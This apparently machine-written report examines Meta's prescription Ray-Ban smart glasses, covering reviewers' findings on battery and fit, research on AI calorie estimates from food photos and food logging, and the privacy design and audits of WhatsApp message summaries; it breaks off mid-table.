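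The reviewers' experience broadly matches the claimed battery life. Engadget's reviewer got well over eight hours with intermittent audio and occasional questions to Meta AI. Lynch found that the battery lasted through most working days, and Hughes found it dependable for ordinary daily use. Both warned that recording a lot of video drains it much faster. Henderson treated eight hours as the maximum.

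Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) impressions* gives battery readings for the standard Gen 2 model. The glasses had 60% left after a two-hour run and 79% after a one-hour run the next day, a rate that would drain the battery in about five hours. After two hours indoors, at a lower volume and with Meta AI commands off, they had 69% left, which works out to roughly six and a half hours. A two-minute call and a minute of video then used another 8%. Someone who listens to music or podcasts all day should therefore expect five or six hours, unless the Optics Styles do much better than the standard frames.

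Even eight hours is only half of a 16-hour waking day. The lenses still correct the wearer's sight when the battery is flat, but the electronics stop working until the glasses are charged in their case. Lynch reported that 20 minutes in the case takes the battery from empty to 50%, or about four more hours at Meta's rate of use. Keeping the electronics running for 16 hours would take two of these breaks, and a wearer without a second pair couldn't see clearly during either.

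This matters more for prescription glasses than for sunglasses, but the reviewers hardly tested it, because Engadget's reviewer also wears contact lenses and TechRadar's writer has another pair of glasses. Hughes raised a more serious problem, which is that he cannot take the glasses off, charge them and put them back on without help. A flat battery may therefore cut off a disabled wearer's calls, navigation or access to assistance.

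### Lenses, calls and audio

The reviews contain little about the quality of the lenses. TechRadar's writer was impressed by his Transitions XTRActive lenses, which darkened even in the car and changed quickly as he went in and out of buildings. He recommended paying extra for Transitions because clear lenses are little use in bright sun and sunglasses are little use indoors. Neither he, Hughes nor Engadget's reviewer discussed blur towards the edges or how thick the lenses looked, and Hughes didn't discuss how well the reading zone worked. These are the most likely problems with a strong or progressive prescription.

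TechRadar's writer found that the microphones picked up his voice with little background noise. Hughes considered calls a strong point and thought the speakers were good for podcasts and casual music, though not hi-fi. The bass was weaker than TechRadar's writer likes, but he still listened for hours without major complaints. Neither reviewer checked whether the extra microphone improves sound pickup compared with the standard Gen 2 glasses.

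Hughes also ran into a bug that sometimes stopped "Hey Meta" and spoken message announcements from working after a phone or WhatsApp call. The only fix he found was to take the glasses off, fold them and put them back on, which he cannot do alone.

Engadget's reviewer described a hardware difference that UploadVR's comparison at launch left out. The Optics Styles have an action button, a tiny extra control at the end of the capture button that the owner can set to run a chosen command. The reviewer set it to read out the latest text message, to avoid saying "Hey Meta" or having every message read aloud automatically.

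### Meta AI and questions about food

The reviewers found Meta AI useful but unreliable. TechRadar's writer used it for Spanish phrases on his honeymoon, and his wife used it to check hair products for ingredients she was allergic to. Lynch asked for 20 facts about a place he planned to visit and got five. Hughes used Meta AI often but would not trust it with every task.

Engadget's reviewer found that Muse Spark made Meta AI faster and better at following the context of a question. The assistant also kept listening for 20 seconds after the reviewer stopped talking. When someone else in the room spoke during that time, it sometimes started answering and drowned them out. Owners can turn off the extended listening but cannot shorten it.

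The same review is the only one that tested nutrition questions first-hand. When the reviewer said "tell me the nutrition info for this", the glasses took a photo, identified the food and gave an estimate. When the reviewer asked "how many calories is this?", Meta AI said it was checking but took no photo, then asked for a description of the food. It gave figures for a medium avocado when the reviewer was looking at a very small one. It correctly recognised a pizza as Sicilian-style but got the toppings and the number of slices wrong.

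The reviewer did not regard these as major mistakes, and they are not for a casual question. They would matter more in a food log, because portion size and the number of slices directly affect the calories recorded. However, the test covered single questions, and none of the five reviewers reported using the food log or WhatsApp summaries. Hughes wrote that he wanted the summaries because catching up on a conversation without picking up his phone would give him more independence.

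### What five happy wearers can establish

The reviews show that the glasses can be comfortable for long periods and that the fit adjustments can work, but they are weak evidence of how often. If one buyer in five could not get a comfortable pair, five randomly chosen buyers would still all get one about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Even if 45% of buyers could not, all five would get one about one time in 20.

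These five reviewers were not chosen at random. Most review gadgets for a living, and their prescriptions seem mild from their descriptions. They all knew which glasses they were wearing and what Meta had promised about the fit. Three of the reviews appeared in titles owned by Future, and the T3 and Shortlist articles carry notices that the publisher may earn a commission when readers buy through their links. That gives the publisher a reason to favour recommendations, although nothing in the reviews shows that it affected a verdict. Hughes spent his own money and considered asking for a refund, which makes his praise more convincing.

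A proper wear trial would recruit people across the full prescription range, with single-vision and progressive lenses and varied head widths and nose shapes. Each person would wear the Optics Styles, a standard Gen 2 pair and an ordinary frame for two weeks each, in random order, all with equivalent lenses. The same opticians would fit every pair and record how many visits each fitting took.

The researchers would weigh each finished pair and measure the pressure on the nose and ears. Someone who did not know Meta's claims could use photographs taken through the day to measure how far the frame had slipped. Wearers would rate their discomfort every few hours and note any headaches or blurring when they read. The glasses would log hours of wear, battery level and time in the case. Wearers would know which frame they had on, but comparing the Blayzer with a version whose hinges were blocked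 at the standard angle would test whether the extra 10 degrees helps.

Such a trial would need about 50 wearers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one point between two frames on a ten-point discomfort scale, assuming the difference varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If all 50 also got a comfortable fit, the researchers could rule out a failure rate above about 6% with 95% confidence. They would have to count anyone who gave up partway through as a failure, because people who stop wearing their glasses are the least likely to write a review.

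## Experiments on food photographs and food logging

When Meta announced the food log in March, it said the log would help people make "healthier, more informed choices". That depends on how accurately Meta AI estimates a meal's nutritional content, how long people keep logging, and whether they then eat differently. In two 2025 studies with weighed food, the better general-purpose AI models' calorie estimates were off by an average of 36% to 42%. People who log their food frequently tend to lose more weight, but a trial that gave patients a calorie-counting app found no measurable benefit after six months.

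### What Meta has described

Meta promised a food log that wearers fill in by voice or photo and that Meta AI uses to give advice. It aimed to add automatic logging later. Meta did not specify which nutrients the log would cover, which food database it would use or how wearers would correct mistakes, and it gave no accuracy figures.

Voice and photo entries have different weaknesses. Someone who says "two boiled eggs and a slice of toast" has already identified and counted the food, so the software only has to look it up. But "a bowl of pasta" doesn't specify the portion size. A photo gives some idea of the size but may not show what is in the sauce. The most accurate entries would probably combine the two.

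Tom's Guide's *I stopped weighing my food* describes how its writer, while cooking chili, told the Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses that she was adding two tablespoons of olive oil and a pound of lean turkey. When she sat down to eat half an hour later, Meta AI included those ingredients in its estimate. The oil adds about 240 kcal to the pot, and a camera could not have detected it in the finished dish.

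She also describes adding a coffee to her food log, which would make hers a rare first-hand account of the feature. However, she says the feature came with an April update, while Meta had scheduled it for that model for later in the summer. She saw outlines and calorie labels over her food, which are not in Meta's release notes for those months. The article is therefore weak evidence that the log had been released, and no evidence that its estimates were accurate, because she didn't weigh anything to check them.

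Owners can already get part of the promised advice by connecting a health app. According to Meta's *How to connect and use fitness apps with AI glasses*, adults can connect Apple Health or Google's Health Connect, and Meta AI then uses up to 30 days of their data, including nutrition, sleep and activity, to personalise its answers. Someone who logs meals in a phone app that shares data with Apple Health could therefore ask the glasses for advice that takes those meals into account. They would still have to log the meals on the phone, a chore Meta wants to remove.

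### From a photo to a calorie count

To estimate calories from a photo, software has to identify the food, estimate its volume, convert the volume to a weight and look up the energy in each gram. The last three steps amount to a simple formula:

energy = volume × density × energy per gram

For example, 400 ml of a stew that weighs 1.05 grams per ml and has 1.4 kcal per gram contains 588 kcal. A multimodal model, which takes both pictures and text, may estimate the total from the photo without calculating each step, but its answer still depends on the same quantities.

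Mistakes in identifying food are rare but can cause very large errors in nutrient estimates. In *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation*, Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on photos of weighed food. Gemini misidentified falafel as meatballs and overestimated the protein by 360%. Claude misidentified scrambled eggs as pasta and overestimated the carbohydrates by 1,788%. A wearer would probably notice errors like these if the app showed the name of the food it had identified.

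Mistakes are harder to spot when foods look alike. In *DietGlance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a food-logging system for smart glasses and let users correct its entries. Users' corrections included changing "Coke" to "Coke Zero" and "steamed" to "fried". A can of ordinary cola has about 140 kcal and the diet version almost none, but they look the same in a glass.

The second step, estimating volume, is difficult because a photo has no built-in scale. A small bowl close to the camera and a large bowl further away can produce the same image. Volume also depends on the cube of length, so a small error in scale causes a larger error in volume. If the software overestimates every length by 10%, it overestimates the volume by 33%. If it mistakes a 28 cm dinner plate for a 26 cm one, it underestimates the volume by about 20%.

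Knowing the distance to the table solves much of this problem. The width of the scene in a photo is twice the distance times the tangent of half the camera's angle of view. Mu, Sun and He (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving Foundation Model Dietary Estimates from Meal Images*, used this formula with iPhones, which can record a depth image alongside the photo. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a single camera, so the model has to estimate the scale from objects of familiar size, such as a fork, a hand or a plate.

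A model may also ignore these clues. When Fridolfsson and colleagues used minimal instructions, the models failed to distinguish small portions from large ones and assumed a typical serving. The researchers had to tell them to compare the food with other objects in the picture, which someone asking a quick question through the glasses is unlikely to do. The same tendency may explain why Meta AI gave Engadget's reviewer figures for a medium avocado when the one in view was very small.

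To convert volume to weight, the software needs the food's density, which is much lower for loose salad leaves than for mashed potato. It then needs the energy per gram, which depends heavily on fat. One tablespoon of oil has about 120 kcal, a fifth of a 600 kcal meal, and is hard to see once it has soaked into vegetables. Lasagne, burritos and filled sandwiches also hide most of their contents under the top layer.

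A good database only partly solves this. The nutrition experts who worked with Jiang and colleagues found that Hong Kong's official food database lacked many mixed dishes, so they had to estimate the ingredients separately, without accounting for seasoning or cooking temperature.

A photo of a full plate shows how much food was served, which may be more than the person ate. *DietDelta* (2026) addresses this by comparing photos from before and after the meal. A wearer would have to remember to take a second photo, and Meta did not mention one in its description of the log.

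### How the errors add up

Suppose Meta AI's estimates of weight are typically off by 25%, its figures for energy per gram are typically off by 15%, and the two errors are unrelated. These percentages are illustrative, and "typically" here means one standard deviation. To combine them, square each error, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.29

The calorie estimate is then typically off by about 29%, or 175 kcal for a 600 kcal meal. With these figures, better weight estimates would help the most. Halving the weight error would reduce the total error to about 20%, while halving the error in energy per gram would reduce it only to about 26%.

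Random errors partly cancel over time because some estimates are too high and others too low. Over a week of 21 equal meals, the typical error in the total falls to 29% divided by the square root of 21, or about 6%. For someone eating 1,800 kcal a day, that is roughly 115 kcal a day, which is small enough for the total to be useful.

Logging more meals does not cancel out a systematic error. If Meta AI underestimates every meal by 15%, it also underestimates the week by 15%. Someone who eats 1,800 kcal a day would see 1,530 in the app. The missing 270 kcal is more than half of the 500 kcal daily deficit that many diets aim for. If the bias were constant, the wearer could still compare one week with another, but could not trust the totals.

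The calculation for random errors also assumes that the error in each meal is independent of the others. Many people eat the same breakfast every day, and a model that gets it wrong on Monday will probably get it wrong in the same way on Tuesday. If someone repeats the same three meals all week, the typical error in the weekly total is about 17%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. Correcting an entry once and saving it would help such a person a lot.

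### Tests on measured meals

The weighed-food tests by Fridolfsson and by Mu are the most useful guides to real errors. Three other studies cover newer models, restaurant food or glasses. *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, by Rodriguez-Jimenez and colleagues, used dishes from a recipe website and a research dataset as well as weighed home cooking. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026) measured how well models estimate the weight of visible food. Jiang and colleagues used pictures from glasses but compared the results with experts' estimates instead of weighing the food.

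| Study | Models | Food | Compared with | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridolfsson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52 photos | Weighed food; labels for ready meals | Energy: 36%, 36% and 64% |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | 78 phone photos | Weighed food | Energy: 41–42% for all three |
| Rodriguez-Jimenez and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 195 dishes | Weighed home meals; existing figures for other dishes | Energy: 123 kcal per dish |
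| *OmniFood-Bench* | Llama 3.2 11B Vision, among others | Homemade, restaurant, packaged and raw food | Reference weights | Weight (Llama): 33%, 32%, 36% and 18% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4V with a nutrition library | Meals of 33 people wearing glasses | Experts' estimates from images | Energy: 9% |

The 123 kcal figure, as cited in *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, is for estimates from the photo alone. The percentages are not strictly comparable either, because Fridolfsson and colleagues averaged each photo's percentage error, while Mu and colleagues divided total error by total energy, which gives large meals more influence.

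Even so, the two weighed-food studies give similar results for the better models. An average error of 36% on a 600 kcal meal is 216 kcal, so the example calculation above somewhat underestimated the error for models of this age.

Individual nutrients were often harder to estimate than calories. In the Fridolfsson test, ChatGPT's average error was 48% for carbohydrates, 61% for protein and 52% for fat. Errors in different nutrients can partly offset each other in the calorie total, so the total may be plausible even when the breakdown is poor. Someone using the log to reach a protein target would need more accurate estimates than someone who only wants a rough idea of their calories.

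Across all 52 photos, ChatGPT and Claude had little overall bias in energy, averaging 10 and 19 kcal too low, while Gemini averaged 65 kcal too high. But all three increasingly underestimated food as portions grew. For each additional 100 kcal on the plate, ChatGPT's estimate rose by about 55 kcal on average. In one photo, it estimated that a 480-gram lentil curry weighed 255 grams.

This pattern is a drawback in a tool meant to help people change how much they eat. If someone cut a meal from 800 to 400 kcal, the log would fall by only 220 kcal. People with large appetites would see totals that are too low, even when averaged over a week.

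When Mu and colleagues told the models how much the food weighed, Gemini's average error for carbohydrates fell from 57% to 20%. This fits with *Reasoning-Driven Food Energy Estimation via Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tanabe and Yanai, 2025), which identified the difficulty of judging food size as a limit on these models. But the correct weight did little to improve the estimates of calories or fat, probably because the models could not tell how much fat each gram contained. If so, a kitchen scale or a depth sensor would not fix the calorie count, and telling Meta AI about the oil might help more.

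Two of these studies tested Meta models. Llama 4 Maverick was about as good as its competitors at estimating calories from phone photos. Llama 3.2, an older and smaller model, did best on raw fruit and vegetables and worst on packaged food, where the wearer could read the weight off the packet. None of the five studies tested Muse Spark or the food log itself.

These models are all old now. Fridolfsson and colleagues ran their tests in September 2024, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Newer models are probably better at recognising dishes and using clues about size, so Muse Spark's errors may be smaller than those in the table. A better model can also guess more accurately how much oil a restaurant uses, but a photo still doesn't show how much a particular cook added.

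Older benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on everyday photos. Google's Nutrition5k, a large set of dishes with measured ingredients, uses overhead pictures from a camera fixed 35.9 cm above the table. Mu and colleagues trained a specialised model on those pictures and their depth images. Its calorie error was 17% on other Nutrition5k dishes but 53% on phone photos. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) reports a similar problem for models that estimate weight. Meta would need to test its food log on pictures taken with the glasses in the places where people eat.

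The log should be compared with how people record food now, which is not very accurate either. Fridolfsson and colleagues cite errors of 20% to 50% in self-reported energy intake when researchers check it with doubly labelled water, a method of measuring how much energy the body burns. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an AI model's portion estimates were off by an average of 46 grams and dietitians' by 49 grams. A photo entry may be no worse than the wearer's own guess for a home-cooked meal, though weighing the ingredients or scanning a packet would still be more accurate.

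### Cameras worn during meals

Jiang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Meta's plan. They used Meta's Aria research glasses with software that detects eating from head movements, sound and pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4V identified the food and estimated the amount, and the system looked up further information in a nutrition library.

Its 9% error for energy is much lower than the errors in the tests with weighed food, but it was measured against human estimates. Ten people with nutrition training, six of them interns, examined the same pictures of the meals, and the researchers compared the system's answers with their average. The system agreed well with them, but if both the experts and the model missed a spoonful of oil, the error would not show up.

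The system agreed less well with the experts on other nutrients, with errors of 21% for fibre, 25% for iron and 75% for potassium. Using the library improved its estimates of sugar, calcium and sodium, which sauces and broths can contain in large amounts. This suggests that Meta's choice of database will matter, especially for people whose diets are poorly represented in American food tables.

Glasses can also take many pictures during a meal, which reveals second helpings and leftovers. In *AI-enabled wearable cameras for assisting dietary assessment in African populations*, 13 people of Ghanaian or Kenyan origin ate weighed food while wearing one camera at eye level and another on the chest. For *Wearable Camera-Based Dietary Assessment of Mother–Father Dyads in Urban and Rural Households*, researchers in Ghana attached a camera to participants' eyeglasses and set it to take a picture every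 15 seconds, including while they cooked. A nutritionist could review the whole sequence, which provides far more information than one photo of a plate but also shows the rest of the room.

A wearable camera can also record food that people forget to report. *Navigating next-gen nutrition care using artificial intelligence-assisted dietary assessment tools* describes a study in which pictures from a wearable camera revealed 265 foods that people had left out when asked what they had eaten. Forgotten snacks cause a systematic error because they always make the recorded total too low. Meta's planned automatic logging could reduce this error more than a better model would.

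Automatic logging only works while people are wearing the glasses. In a four-week study by Jiang and colleagues, 16 people recorded 821 meals and snacks but missed another 245, or 23% of the total. This was partly because the Aria glasses had a short battery life, and partly because the researchers could not fit prescription lenses, so some participants could not wear them all the time. The Optics Styles would solve the second problem, and a prescription pair that people wear all day makes sense for food logging. But their battery lasts about eight hours with light use, and frequent photos would shorten that.

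### Whether food logs improve diets

Even a perfectly accurate food log would help only if people used it and responded to it. Researchers have long studied this, mostly in weight-loss programmes. *Self-Monitoring in Weight Loss* (Burke, Wang and Sevick, 2011) reviewed 22 studies, 15 of them about recording food, and found that people who monitored themselves more consistently lost more weight. The review rated the evidence as weak, partly because most participants were white women and the studies relied on self-reports.

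The link also does not prove that logging causes weight loss. People motivated enough to record every meal may also cook more carefully and exercise more. Someone whose diet is going badly may stop logging because the numbers are discouraging. Either would produce the same link even if logging had no effect.

Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to use a log or not. Laing and colleagues (2014) tested MyFitnessPal, a popular calorie-counting app, this way in 212 overweight primary care patients. After six months, the average difference in weight between patients introduced to the app and those who received usual care was 0.3 kg, well within the range of chance. Most users liked the app, but logins fell sharply after the first month.

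Meta could reasonably reply that its log is meant to fix this, since typing in meals is tedious and a spoken entry takes a few seconds. *Log Often, Lose More* (Harvey et al., 2019) provides some support. Participants in its 24-week online programme spent an average of 23 minutes a day recording food in the first month and 15 minutes in the sixth. Those who logged more often lost more weight, but the time they spent was not clearly related to their results. If logging more often caused the greater weight loss, quick entries could work as well as slow ones.

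An older trial shows that easier logging does not guarantee greater weight loss. Burke and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 210 people in a weight-loss programme to a paper diary, a handheld computer, or a handheld computer that also sent daily feedback. Over six months, the typical participant kept up with 55% of the recording on paper, 80% on the handheld computer, and 90% on the handheld computer with feedback. Average weight loss did not differ significantly between the groups, but 63% of people who received feedback lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 46% of the paper group. Prompt feedback may therefore be more valuable than easy entry, and Meta AI could provide both.

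There is less evidence on photos. Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared a calorie-tracking app with a photo app in a six-month pilot of about 40 people. Only the calorie-tracking group lost a significant amount of weight. That doesn't prove that one method is better than the other, especially in such a small group. Meta's log would attach nutrient information to each photo, so it would be closer to a calorie tracker than to a photo diary.

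Fully automatic logging could even remove a useful pause, because stopping to write down a biscuit may make someone reconsider a second one. No trial seems to have tested this with smart glasses. *Empowering Health Through Digital Lifelong Prevention*, a review of earlier reviews, found that researchers mainly use wearable cameras to measure what people eat, rather than to get them to eat better.

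The four-week study by Jiang and colleagues did try to change diets, and its results look encouraging at first. Participants' recorded intake of energy, fat and carbohydrates fell, while their intake of fibre and iron rose. Several said they were eating more vegetables or drinking fewer sugary drinks. One participant who had rarely eaten vegetables started eating them.

However, the study had no control group, and the participants knew that researchers were watching what they ate. They were 24 to 33 years old and received about $17 a week. The study measured success by the system's own record, which missed nearly a quarter of the meals. Some of the missed meals were formal dinners, where people may eat more. A fall in recorded calories could therefore come partly from changes in which meals people recorded. The study shows that some people find the advice from such glasses useful for a month,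 but it can't show that the glasses improved their diets.

### Calorie tracking and eating disorders

Closer attention to calories is a risk for some people. Levinson, Fewell and Brosof (2017) surveyed 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder. About three quarters had used MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users felt it had contributed to their disorder. Simpson and Mazzeo (2017) found that among 493 college students, those who tracked calories were more concerned about eating and restricted their diets more than those who did not.

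These surveys cannot determine which came first. A person who is already anxious about food has a reason to download a calorie counter, so the app may be a symptom, a cause or both. The patients' own accounts deserve weight because patients can notice when an app makes things worse, but those accounts do not show how many people track calories without harm.

In a randomised trial of 200 undergraduate women, Hahn and colleagues (2021) had half of them use MyFitnessPal for about a month and found no effect on eating-disorder risk or other measures of mental health. This is good evidence against the idea that calorie counting quickly harms most young women. It is much weaker evidence about people who are already vulnerable, because the trial recruited women at low risk. A month is also short for a disorder that can develop over years.

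Meta plans to limit the log to adults, which excludes many people at the age when eating disorders often begin. It has not described any check for a history of disordered eating, or a way to hide the calorie figures while keeping the rest of the log, though the latter would be easy to add. Automatic logging would also need an obvious off switch, because someone who depends on the glasses to see cannot leave them at home to avoid being tracked.

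### Asking Meta AI what to eat

Language models give reasonable general advice about food but occasionally make serious mistakes. Jiang and colleagues asked three nutrition experts to rate suggestions their system had written for 33 people. The experts scored accuracy at 4.8 out of 5 with the nutrition library and 4.6 without it. Suggestions written without the library were also nearly as relevant and easy to follow, so most of the quality came from the model itself. Some participants still found the advice hard to use because their canteen offered few healthy dishes.

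The same paper also discusses less favourable studies. In one, dietitians found that the information from language models often fell short of professional standards and included falsehoods. In another, ChatGPT's advice was generally accurate, but it could suggest meals containing an ingredient the person was allergic to. For someone with an allergy, one such mistake matters more than a high average score. Both studies used older models, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but a wearer with an allergy should still check the ingredients.

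Meta's example question, about what to eat for more energy, is harder to answer well than it looks. In nutrition, "energy" means calories, but the person asking probably feels tired. A model with no other information can only give standard advice, such as eating regular meals with some protein and fibre, which is sensible but easy to find elsewhere.

If the food log shows that the wearer often eats nothing until two in the afternoon, Meta AI could point that out. Some participants in the four-week study started eating breakfast after the system drew their attention to their meal times. Pointing out such a pattern requires only the time of each meal, so errors in the calorie count would not matter.

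Tiredness often has causes other than food, such as poor sleep or a medical condition. Meta AI could take poor sleep into account only if the wearer has connected a sleep tracker. Low iron is another possible cause, but a food log cannot diagnose it. The system on the Aria glasses differed from the experts by 25% on iron, and even a perfect record of iron eaten would not show how much the body had absorbed. Ideally, Meta AI would ask how long the tiredness has lasted and suggest seeing a doctor if it persists.

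Jiang and colleagues also found that people with no experience of diet tracking tended to accept the AI's analysis without questioning it. A spoken reply may make this worse, because someone wearing glasses without a screen hears a single number with no range. Saying "probably between 400 and 700 calories" would be as easy as saying "550", and would show how uncertain the estimate is.

### How US regulators classify food logs

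A food log for general health does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. Since 2016, US law has excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, gives weight management as an example of an acceptable purpose. The guidance does not cover products that claim to treat obesity or an eating disorder.

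Meta's description of the log falls well within the exclusion, so Meta does not have to show the FDA that the calorie estimates are accurate before it releases the feature. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading advertising, but usually only after a product is on sale.

The position would change if Meta offered the log for managing diabetes. Some people with diabetes take about one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. Mu and colleagues found an average error of 57% for Gemini. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, an error of that size would be 34 grams, or more than three units of insulin. An overdose that large could cause dangerously low blood sugar, so a wearer who takes insulin should not use a photo estimate to choose a dose.

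## Technical evidence on WhatsApp summaries

Unlike a food log, which holds what the wearer chose to record, a WhatsApp summary is made from messages that other people wrote, usually expecting only the group to read them.

Meta says the glasses will handle these summaries "on-device," which is plausible, but it has not explained whether that means on the phone or on the glasses. It has published much more evidence about the summaries in WhatsApp's phone app, which run on its servers and have been through two outside audits. It has not given an error rate for either kind of summary.

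### Summaries, recall and messages read aloud

Meta's *How to set up message announcement and readout on AI glasses* describes separate switches for announcing a new message and for reading it out automatically. When the glasses read a message aloud, they convert the sender's text to speech without selecting from it or rewording it, so the worst likely mistake is a mispronounced name.

Listening to 60 messages of 12 words each takes four and a half minutes at 160 words a minute. A 50-word summary takes less than 20 seconds. To write it, a model has to select the important messages, combine them and keep track of who wrote what.

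Recall is a narrower task. To answer "What did Jamie suggest for dinner?", the model has to find Jamie's messages, distinguish suggestions from passing comments, and detect whether Jamie later suggested something else. The answer may be only a few words long, which is convenient but gives the wearer little context for judging whether it is correct.

In November, Meta's *How to call and message on AI glasses* still covered making calls, sending messages and having messages read aloud, but not summaries or recall, so the March announcement remains the main description of how the feature works.

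### Where an encrypted chat is readable

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the sender's phone scrambles each message with keys that only the members' devices hold, so WhatsApp's servers pass along messages they cannot read. A language model cannot summarise scrambled text, so it must either run on a member's device or receive a readable copy from one.

Most AI services use the second method. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that AI on servers normally requires the provider to see the user's request. If the glasses sent a group chat to an ordinary AI server, Meta would have a readable copy even though encryption between the members still worked.

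"End-to-end encrypted" describes how a message travels between people, but it does not limit what an app does with the text after decrypting it. Meta's privacy promise for the glasses therefore depends mostly on its claim that processing happens "on-device".

### The on-device claim

Both versions of Meta's March announcement use nearly the same sentence about on-device processing, and neither names the device or the model. Other Meta documents offer some clues but don't settle which device and model are used.

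Meta's wording elsewhere suggests that "on device" means on the glasses. In a disclosure about the data its glasses generate, Meta (2025) lists storage "on device" separately from storage on the linked phone. Meta also states on its messaging help page that voice commands during a call, such as "mute" and "hang up", run "on your device" and that it stores nothing from the call.

The glasses can run some language software themselves. UploadVR reported in March that owners had to download language packs to the glasses for live translation. Meta also lists on-device captions for calls on Meta Ray-Ban Display. That model can show up to 30 WhatsApp threads, so message text reaches at least one model of the glasses.

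The hardware makes it more likely that the summaries are generated on the phone than on the glasses. Summarising a group chat is much harder than recognising a handful of call commands. A language model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 1.5 GB of memory for its weights alone, and the glasses would have to run it on a battery small enough to fit inside them. A recent phone has far more memory and power. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it promoted the two smallest for use on phones and gave summarising a person's last 10 messages as an example. A phone could therefore produce the summaries, although Meta has not said that it uses Llama 3.2 for this feature.

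If the on-device claim is accurate, either device would keep the chat itself off Meta's servers. The claim would be misleading if "on-device" also covered the sealed servers behind the phone app's summaries, but Meta's own terminology counts against that reading. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) presents those servers as an option for tasks that on-device processing cannot handle.

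The spoken request may leave the phone even if the messages do not. Most questions to Meta AI go to Meta's servers, and the company keeps a log of voice interactions. The sentence "These interactions are processed on-device" could cover everything from the wearer's voice to the spoken reply, or only the step in which a model reads the chat. If the question about Jamie is sent to Meta, it reveals a name and a dinner plan, and a stored copy of the answer would reveal part of the chat.

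Follow-up questions raise the same problem. A wearer who hears that the group has chosen a restaurant may ask when it opens, and Meta AI would probably need the internet to answer. Meta has not described how it separates that request from the private chat that prompted it. Meta Ray-Ban Display also keeps a history of recent AI conversations, but Meta has not said whether the history includes summaries.

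Meta has not disclosed which device generates the summaries, which model it runs, whether the spoken request reaches Meta's servers, or whether Meta keeps the request or the answer. It has briefly stated whether it stores commands given during calls, and it could easily do the same for summaries.

Someone with access to the feature could test part of the claim by letting the phone receive some messages, turning off Wi-Fi and mobile data but leaving Bluetooth on, and then asking for a summary. If they got one, a local model must have written it. A failure would prove less, because the glasses might need the internet to understand the request even if a local model writes the summary.

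Users can also test the on-device claim by turning on WhatsApp reports that record each request to Private Processing, including which version of WhatsApp made it. If asking the glasses for a summary added an entry, that would contradict the claim.

### Message Summaries in the phone app

WhatsApp launched the phone version of its message summaries in June 2025, at first for people in the US chatting in English. According to Engadget's *AI-powered chat summaries are coming to WhatsApp*, users tap a "Summarize privately" banner above their unread messages and get a few bullet points. The feature is off by default.

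The phone sends the messages to a Meta data centre rather than summarising them locally. Private Processing summarises them there, on hardware that Meta says it cannot see inside.

In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reviewed the service for the security firm NCC Group and listed what the phone sends. Each request contains a random identifier, the phone's country setting and the messages from oldest to newest, each with its sender's WhatsApp display name. The phone leaves out photos, audio, video and messages that have already disappeared.

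Some of these choices could affect accuracy. In the version that NCC Group examined, Android phones included the captions of photos and videos but iPhones did not. Two members of the same group could therefore get different summaries of the same messages. If two people use the display name Jamie, the model may not be able to tell them apart.

### How Private Processing handles a request

The phone first asks Meta for an anonymous credential, a digital token that proves a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. The phone can use the token only a limited number of times.

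Next, the phone wraps its request in an extra layer of encryption and sends it through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but not the request's contents. It removes the address and forwards the request to Meta, which removes the outer layer, checks the token and chooses a server. Since Meta does not know who sent the request, a dishonest employee cannot easily direct one person's chats to a compromised machine.

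In the October 2026 version of its white paper, Meta explains that some features use the relay only for this first stage, then connect directly to the chosen server, which can reveal the user's internet address to the company. For these features, Meta relies on random server selection and strict limits on retries to stop anyone from targeting a particular user.

Before sending any messages, the phone checks the server through a process called attestation. The messages go to a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the server. An AMD chip takes a digital fingerprint of the virtual machine's software and signs it with a key unique to that chip.

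The phone then makes several checks:

- The signature traces back to AMD, and the chip has recent enough security updates.
- The reply includes a random number from the phone, so nobody can reuse an old one.
- Cloudflare, another internet company, has recorded the same software fingerprint in its log.
- The software has not expired, and Meta has not withdrawn it.

The phone sends the messages only if every check passes, and encrypts them with a key that only it and the virtual machine have. A coordinating program in the virtual machine passes the messages to a summarising model, which runs in a separate sealed machine with an Nvidia graphics processor. A second model checks whether the summary meets Meta's content standards, which is different from checking whether it reports the messages accurately.

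The server encrypts the summary and returns it to the phone. There is little to delete afterward, because the system writes no messages to disk and the model's working memory lasts only as long as the request. Meta's engineers cannot log in to the virtual machines, but they do receive error reports and usage figures, which filters are supposed to keep free of chat content.

Some other AI features on the same system can search the web. To do so, the model writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it unencrypted outside the sealed hardware. Meta does not attach the user's identity and lets the user see the exact query, but even a short query can contain something private.

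### What the outside audits found

Two security firms examined Private Processing in 2025, and both found serious problems. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group spent 115 person-days on it and reported 21 findings. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them high severity. The table shows the most instructive examples.

| Weakness | What it could have allowed | Fix | Auditor |
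|---|---|---|---|
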